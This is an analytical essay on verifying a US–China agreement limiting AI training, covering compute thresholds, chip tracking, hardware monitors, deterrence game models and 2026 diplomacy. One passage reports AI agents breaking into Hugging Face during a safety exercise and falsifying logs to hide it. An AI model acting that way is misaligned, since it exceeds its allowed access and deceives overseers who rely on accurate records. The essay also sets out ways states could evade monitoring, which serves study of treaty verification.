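Coe and Vaynman question whether politics is the root of the problem. They argue that verification divides politicians because each side, fearing exposure, refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1963 talks fit both views. Soviet fears of spying were a reason to resist each extra visit. But Khrushchev had already agreed in principle to allow some, and it is hard to see what military secret seven visits would have exposed that three would not.

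The treaty signed that summer avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Starting in the 1970s, a Group of Scientific Experts from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete ban, and negotiators used much of its work in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Its members agreed on much of the science before their governments agreed on a treaty.

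## What could be checked in an agreement on AI

AI does not yet have a counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts. Researchers have proposed many ways to check an agreement on AI, but most of the devices they describe either don't exist or have had little testing against a determined cheat.

Suppose that states A and B agree to declare in advance every AI training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Training is the computation that turns data into an AI model, and an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) mentions that the United States briefly required companies to report models above the same threshold. Daley examines an agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Both could keep building more powerful systems, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.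 He thinks such a deal is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

### The traces of a training run

A could violate the agreement in three ways. It could understate the size of a declared run, carry out an undeclared run in a data centre that B knows about, or carry one out in a data centre that B does not know about.

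How much evidence a run leaves depends on its size. Suppose each of A's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip manages. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. A lower threshold would require B to find much smaller sites:

| Threshold (operations) | Chips that reach it in 290 days | Power | What is visible from outside |
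|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

The descriptions of the smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper cites a program for reading satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the four proposed treaties the paper compares would prohibit runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and satellites would be of little use at the lower end.

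The chips themselves are easier to follow, at least when they are new, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as the run in the example needs, although nothing suggests that one owner has them all.

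A large training run also leaves records, such as code, computer logs and electricity bills, and involves many people who might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises these possibilities into six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check every part of an agreement.

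| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | A's chips keep signed records of what they compute | Some chips have them, but probably not securely enough |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| **Physical sensors** | Meters record power use and similar signs | Needs new methods of analysis |
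| **Whistleblower schemes** | Employees report violations safely | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question employees | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| **National intelligence** | Each state spies on the other | Already in use, but of uncertain reliability |

Features built into the chips would show B the most, but B would have to trust hardware that A owns and may have designed. Flaws in those features might be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

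A separate device avoids some of this difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies one that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the data that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. B would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require A to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data against A's declarations. If A had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would not stop a hidden run, but A would find it hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed, provided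 that inspectors had made sure there were no other cables.

Power meters are simpler, but they measure energy, while the treaty limits operations. The energy an operation takes depends on the kind of arithmetic and on settings that A controls. Suppose the declared run could use from 100 to 150 units of energy. If the meter shows 150, A may have done the run inefficiently, or it may have done it efficiently and used the other 50 units on a hidden run.

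Kimpson and colleagues measured the size of this gap on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's peak capacity in the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster type. Under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could also re-run the declared work. A might not manage to hide that much in practice. But 5.9 per cent of the peak capacity of 100,000 chips like those in the example would be enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days.

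### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that most technical methods need years of research, but argues that physical access can often substitute for them. For instance, A could show where its chips are by installing chips that report their own location, once someone has made them hard to tamper with. Or it could immediately start letting inspectors count its existing chips and put up cameras to check that none leave.

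Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read A's code.

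Access helps only at sites B knows about. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, especially because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread a computation over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover.

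Their plan depends on a neutral data centre that A and B would build and guard together. A's own data centres would produce codes, much like the hashes described above, that committed A to a particular record of its work. A would then send the full record to the neutral centre, which would test it and tell B only whether A had complied. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install the separate devices in as little as several months, whereas new features in AI chips would take years to spread. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". The five years also start only when governments begin the effort. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated cryptographic methods of proving what a training run had done as "requires R&D".

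### Why the weakest part matters most

A violator needs only one way to cheat, so it will choose the one on which it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Some invented figures for the example agreement show what this means:

| How A cheats | Chance of detection at first | With much better checks at declared sites | With a whistleblower scheme instead |
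|---|---|---|---|
| **Understates a declared run** | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| **Hides a run in a known data centre** | 80% | 99% | 88% |
| **Uses a secret data centre** | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| **Chooses the safest of the three** | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Better checks at declared sites do nothing to deter A, because it can still use a secret data centre. The whistleblower scheme in the last column catches only 40 per cent of violations, but it works wherever they happen. With the scheme, a secret data centre goes undetected only if the original methods miss it (probability 0.8) and nobody reports it (probability 0.6), which happens 48 per cent of the time. The chance of detection therefore rises to 52 per cent, just above the 50 per cent needed to deter a one-time violation in the missile game.

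The low figure for secret data centres is invented, but the ranking has some support. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as thresholds fall. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner tried hard to hide it.

Layers add less protection when they fail together. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers independently caught 30 per cent of violations, together they would catch 88 per cent. But A might defeat both the whistleblower scheme and the interviews by using only a small, loyal staff, so the real figure would be lower. The weakest-part rule is also only approximate. A might find a secret data centre too expensive and accept a greater risk elsewhere, or it might split a run between a known site and a secret one so that neither part looked large enough to matter. To guard against such splitting,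 Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive to violations half the size of the treaty's limit.

### What a count of operations misses

A treaty counts operations because chips are physical and fairly easy to count, but its purpose is to limit what the resulting AI system can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. 
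A run of that size would take 1,100 chips 290 days. A would not have to declare it, and B would probably not notice the building in satellite images. As with the whaling quotas, the treaty could fail in its purpose even if every member complied.

Daley points out that a model can also gain abilities without a new training run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better with more computation at the time of use. A state could therefore get a more capable system by using its chips to run an existing model for longer. A limit on training would not cover this, and the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart recommend are designed to permit it.

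Negotiators could lower the threshold as training improved, and extend it to other uses. One of the treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. But each reduction would mean monitoring more owners and smaller buildings. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build such systems.

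### Research that fits on eight chips

Governments might instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions, and explains why this research is harder to detect than a large training run. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading AI models with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. These experiments took around 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the example's threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

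Researchers leave other traces. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview them and intelligence agencies could watch for secret recruitment. An agreement could also reward whistleblowers, as American financial regulators have done, paying out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could require AI companies to register research plans, keep records and let software scan their code for forbidden work, but these requirements would cover only organisations that had declared themselves.

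Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a large cluster to test its methods or benefit from them. Inspectors could therefore look for undeclared methods in the training code used on every large cluster known to B. They might miss the original experiments but still prevent A from using the results, unless A also had a large secret data centre.

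Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research within several years. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so there would be fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. For this reason, he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. His catalogue lists mechanisms that governments could try, but does not measure how often each would work. He estimates that criminalising the research would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he acknowledges that this is speculative.

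### Chips that block a forbidden run

All these methods can detect violations only after they have begun. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could prevent some of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip had done and leave governments to decide how to respond, or it could enforce a rule. Under the example agreement, it would count the operations in each training run and stop the chip from continuing past 10²⁶ unless A had declared the run.

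With enforcement built in, B would not have to detect the violation and decide on a punishment before the run finished. But B would have to trust the device, which its rival might have designed or made. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply one of two processors and that the device should shut down if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also oversee the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

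Suppose inspectors examined one device in a thousand and always recognised tampering. If 1,000 devices had been altered, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would almost certainly find one if 10,000 had been altered, the number needed for the training run in the example. They would probably miss a single altered device. That would matter little for a limit on large training runs, but one device might be enough to copy a powerful model and take it out of the system.

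FlexHEGs also would not affect chips made without them, so inspectors would still have to find and register the older chips. The power to block a run is dangerous, because a state that controlled the rules could shut down its rival's computers. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules, with a basic set to fall back on if they disagree. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but in 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the technology as needing research.

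### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, B might ask how many chips A has, how they are connected and how heavily A uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly A could expand its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. Daley argues that AI intensifies this conflict, because software that finds violations in monitoring data can also find secrets there. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory conducts experiments. A must also consider what B could learn from stored data in a few years, with better software.

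In Daley's account, this fear leads A to restrict the data it provides, which leaves B less certain that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement in B use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make A more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore reduce the chance of an agreement. Daley supports this with the history of nuclear talks, not with evidence from AI. The result also isn't inevitable, since a device that let B detect far more violations while revealing only a little more about A would make agreement easier.

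Daley proposes that monitoring systems should have "filterability", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let A check what they collected, kept and passed on. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed partly does this, since A can read every hash that goes to B. But a state could combine even limited data with satellite images and reports from its spies, and Daley says that filterability's effectiveness against such an adversary is still conjecture.

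He also wants the two sides to test disputed weaknesses together, using methods agreed in advance, before they take fixed positions in negotiations. An opponent who claimed that A could hide a large run would then have to demonstrate it in these tests. Independent scientists would repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results were, but keep methods secret where publishing them would help someone cheat. The tests would have to run in short cycles, because results about today's chips and training methods would soon be out of date. The work could begin unofficially, but either government could dismiss the results if it distrusted the panel running the tests.

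## Whether repeated play can hold an AI agreement together

B could learn from joint tests how likely it is to notice a secret training run. Whether that chance deters A depends on what B could still do after noticing. If one secret run gave A a lead that B could never close, B's threat to stop complying would no longer deter A.

### When a breakout ends the game

In the missile game at δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection deters A if the two sides play every year, but the chance must be 50 per cent if they play only once. Patience doesn't lower the required chance in a single play, because a patient government cares more about the lasting gains from a decisive victory as well as the future it is risking. Suppose a successful breakout brings A 5 in every year from now on, while a breakout that B discovers in time brings it 1 in every year. At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 30, success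 50 and failure 10. A stands to gain 20 or lose 20, so it complies only if B has at least an even chance of catching it. A different δ changes all three values in the same proportion, so the required chance stays at 50 per cent.

A government would rarely know in advance whether a lead would be decisive. Suppose an undetected violation settles the contest for good with some probability, and otherwise gives A one year at 5 before it returns to the cap. At δ = 0.9, the detection needed is:

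| Chance that an undetected violation settles the contest | Lowest p at which A complies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

If there is no chance of a decisive lead, B must catch at least 9 per cent of violations, rather than the earlier 11, because B responds within the year. A 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead raises this minimum to 16 per cent. Greater patience on A's part lowers the minimum much less once a decisive lead is likely. If the chance is one half, B must catch at least a third of violations however patient A is.

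Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that AI could provide a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Their reason is that the leading state would also have to reduce the harm it expected from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. But a small lead in AI may grow into a large one. Governments may also act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if one is impossible, and a government that expected to lose permanently might attack before its rival gained that advantage.

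Patell and Guest are writing about an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the difficulty they describe also applies to a treaty on AI training. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the advantage and then stop, like the player in Sobel's model. Patell and Guest see one reason for more optimism, which is that a rival that expects to catch up needs to believe the promise only until it does.

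### A pause as a single decision

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI agreement in which a breakout can be decisive. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop making their AI systems more capable for 36 months, while both continue research on safety. Either can secretly start again. If the other finds out within the response window, it restarts too and the two race. If it finds out too late, the violator wins control of the technology. The payoffs to each country, with the letters used earlier, are:

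| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause (R) | 2.5 |
| Both race (P) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that breaks out.

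The detection formula from the one-time missile game applies directly:

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

The threshold is lower than the missile game's 50 per cent because an undetected violation would leave a state only 0.7 better off than compliance, while a detected one would leave it 1.5 worse off.

A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a breakout, but a violator that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The pause therefore depends on each government deciding that the attempt isn't worthwhile, and each has to guess how much the other values victory. If a breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise to 62.5 per cent.

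Monitoring must also leave both countries better off than they would be in a race. In the model, monitoring discovers violations at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of discovering one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 per cent chance over 12 months requires an m of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Because a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Even at that limit, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of discovering a breakout within 12 months, so a government that insisted on better than even odds could not get monitoring that both countries would accept.

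### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country improves its systems, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It gets 81 per cent of its early progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer. By month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. Since the leader has less time to respond, monitoring has to work faster, which costs more:

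| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, and the pause is worth more than that until the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

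At half the monitoring cost, the pause holds through month 31.8, and a breakout begun after that could not succeed before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, the two countries never agree to pause. A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the pause holds only until month 10.9.

Gan suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart. It would also help if both countries committed to the same verified safety research, which would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In his example, this commitment extends the pause to month 25.5. A series of short pauses would follow Oye's advice to divide a large exchange into smaller ones, but each renewal would begin with a shorter window than the last.

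Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the two could not start a pause at the normal monitoring cost, but could at half that cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, the result depends on how long a lead must be to decide the contest. If six months is enough, they can't agree to pause at all. If it takes 12 months, the pause holds until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

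Gan's main example also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is enough to win. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

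### How far to trust the eighteen months

The payoffs are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The model also assumes that every finding of a violation is true. If a country that kept the pause had a 10 per cent chance of setting off a race through a false finding, the detection threshold would rise from 32 to 39 per cent. The monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

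The game also has only one round of decisions, so a violator has no later agreements to lose. Gan thinks repeated renewal could make cooperation easier by giving future payoffs more weight in present decisions. His working paper has not been peer reviewed. He used Claude, an AI system, to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. The payoff arithmetic is easy to confirm by hand, but the date of month 18.9 also depends on the simulation.

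In the model, a more dangerous race gives both countries more reason to keep the pause but makes the threat to restart less believable. With the payoffs above, a country that discovers a breakout prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risk from the scenario on which he bases his simulation, where an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting, so its threat does not deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to become credible, but the pause can then be supported only until month 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the countries soon stop paying for monitoring.

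### "We don't have trust and we can't verify"

David Sacks, a leading adviser to President Trump on AI, rejects an agreement with China on the pace of AI. He told Fox News in September 2026 that China had already refused to slow down, and that nobody could check whether it kept its promises, whereas Soviet promises could be checked during the Cold War. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He said an agreement would "just hand the whole ball game to China".

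His last phrase assumes that a lead would be decisive, and Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". If they are right, a treaty needs roughly the one-time level of detection, and present methods may not be able to find a secret data centre that reliably. But reciprocity requires only that each side can see what the other is doing, not that they trust each other. Sacks's comparison also leaves out the 1963 test ban, which covered only the tests that each superpower could detect from outside. An AI agreement could similarly begin with very large data centres, although a state could still break out using smaller ones.

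The Associated Press reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state media raised a similar objection, writing that substantive talks would have to wait until the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Sacks's argument also doesn't account for the dangers of an uncontrolled race. In the one-time formula, the more both sides fear a race, the less detection they need, as long as the threat to restart it remains credible.

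In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for keeping the restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips, but wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Gan's simulations partly support this combination. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's discoveries lengthens it to 14.9. But Gan doesn't model the political reaction. China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

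### Verification within a few years

The researchers who think states could verify an AI agreement disagree with Sacks mainly about what is possible soon. Harack and colleagues estimate that preparation would take five years. Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic version of their hardware system fairly quickly and reach a very high degree of assurance given enough time. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which combines chip tracking, limits on training and a ban on dangerous research, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But they also say that the political will doesn't exist, and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

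These proposals rely on countries being able to respond effectively after they detect a violation. Aarne and Petrie explicitly assume that retaliation can deter any detectable attack on their system. That assumption is reasonable if a violator is caught while still far from a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues would halt research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the halt came early, a violator would still have a long way to go. The same monitoring would deter less if both countries were already close to superintelligence when they began it.

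### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, is the most detailed public proposal for a US–China agreement. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

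The plan accepts that a state could hide some chips. A comment on *additional research for plan a*, a post by a project member, quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China prepares for a year and that the United States carries out its part competently. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, 150 times as many as the example run of 10²⁶ operations needs. The hidden programme would still be small compared with the declared ones, which would have grown much larger by then.

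Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's view that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of chips and that the monitoring technology is one or two years away. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about tracing. In their work, about 5 per cent of leading chips would remain unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project gives a covert programme less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. That conclusion holds under the missile game's payoffs, where a 10 per cent chance would tempt A only if victory were worth more than 21, seven times as much as compliance. A government that believed in a decisive advantage might value victory that highly. The project's estimate therefore depends more on a hidden programme being slow than on perfect detection.

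A deal that slowed the United States would give China a reason to sign, but not a reason to cheat. China would get the same slowdown by complying, and could lose it if it were caught running a covert programme. This answers one reader's objection that China would benefit from the slowdown even if its covert programme failed.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the one Gan's example supports, but a hidden programme under Plan A differs from the one in his model. The response window in Gan's model shrinks because the violator's computing power keeps growing. If inspectors could stop new chips from reaching a hidden programme, the programme would not speed up in this way.

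An open breakout would be harder to contain. Plan A lets declared computing power grow while restricting new training methods, because methods can leak to a hidden programme and chips can't. The post cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this accumulates "dry tinder", meaning computers that governments could quickly use in a race if the agreement collapsed. It acknowledges that limiting the chips themselves would be easier to enforce, but the declared programmes would then have a smaller advantage over a hidden one. Plan A partly addresses the risk of a race by placing each side's newest computers where the other can reach them. This preserves the means of retaliation that repeated play needs, because a government that left the deal could lose the advantage it hoped to gain.

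In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption. According to the post, political support is likely to grow as AI affects the world more. But covert programmes would be more dangerous if the agreement began late, when AI was already speeding up its own development. Waiting for more support may therefore make the agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

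### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official diplomacy has been far more modest. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting planned for the autumn as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. At their Washington summit in late September, the two leaders established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents.

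The channel has no published threshold for what counts as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments also have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

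Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might not know that it had anything to report.

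The incident channel would not reveal a secret training run, because it carries only what a government chooses to disclose. It could still help by reducing false alarms. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by accident, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But a state that has violated an agreement could also use the channel to claim that the violation was an accident.

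Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods could make it easier to agree on later inspection results, but they don't show which models a country has built.

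After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but he described it in two ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first obligation is much broader, since an army makes many decisions that are not major operations. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. The official Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

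A violation of this understanding would be very hard to detect. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer chose its target. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds follows the wording but perhaps not its purpose. Without a text, a government accused of a violation could also say that it had never accepted the rule in that form. The understanding may still influence how commanders plan, but neither side could use it to check the other.

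In September, according to The Tribune, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union asked the United Nations to consider a body modeled on the IAEA that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Companies have gone further than the two governments by promising to accept outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent experts work inside the company as evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. If the evaluators had full access to training records and could publish what they found, they could notice and report a training run that broke a promise, even if managers wanted to hide it. They might also provide the evidence about American companies that the Chinese account had asked for, if Beijing trusted them. But the pledges are voluntary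 and cover only the companies that made them, so the evaluators would not see a military programme or a secret data centre in either country.
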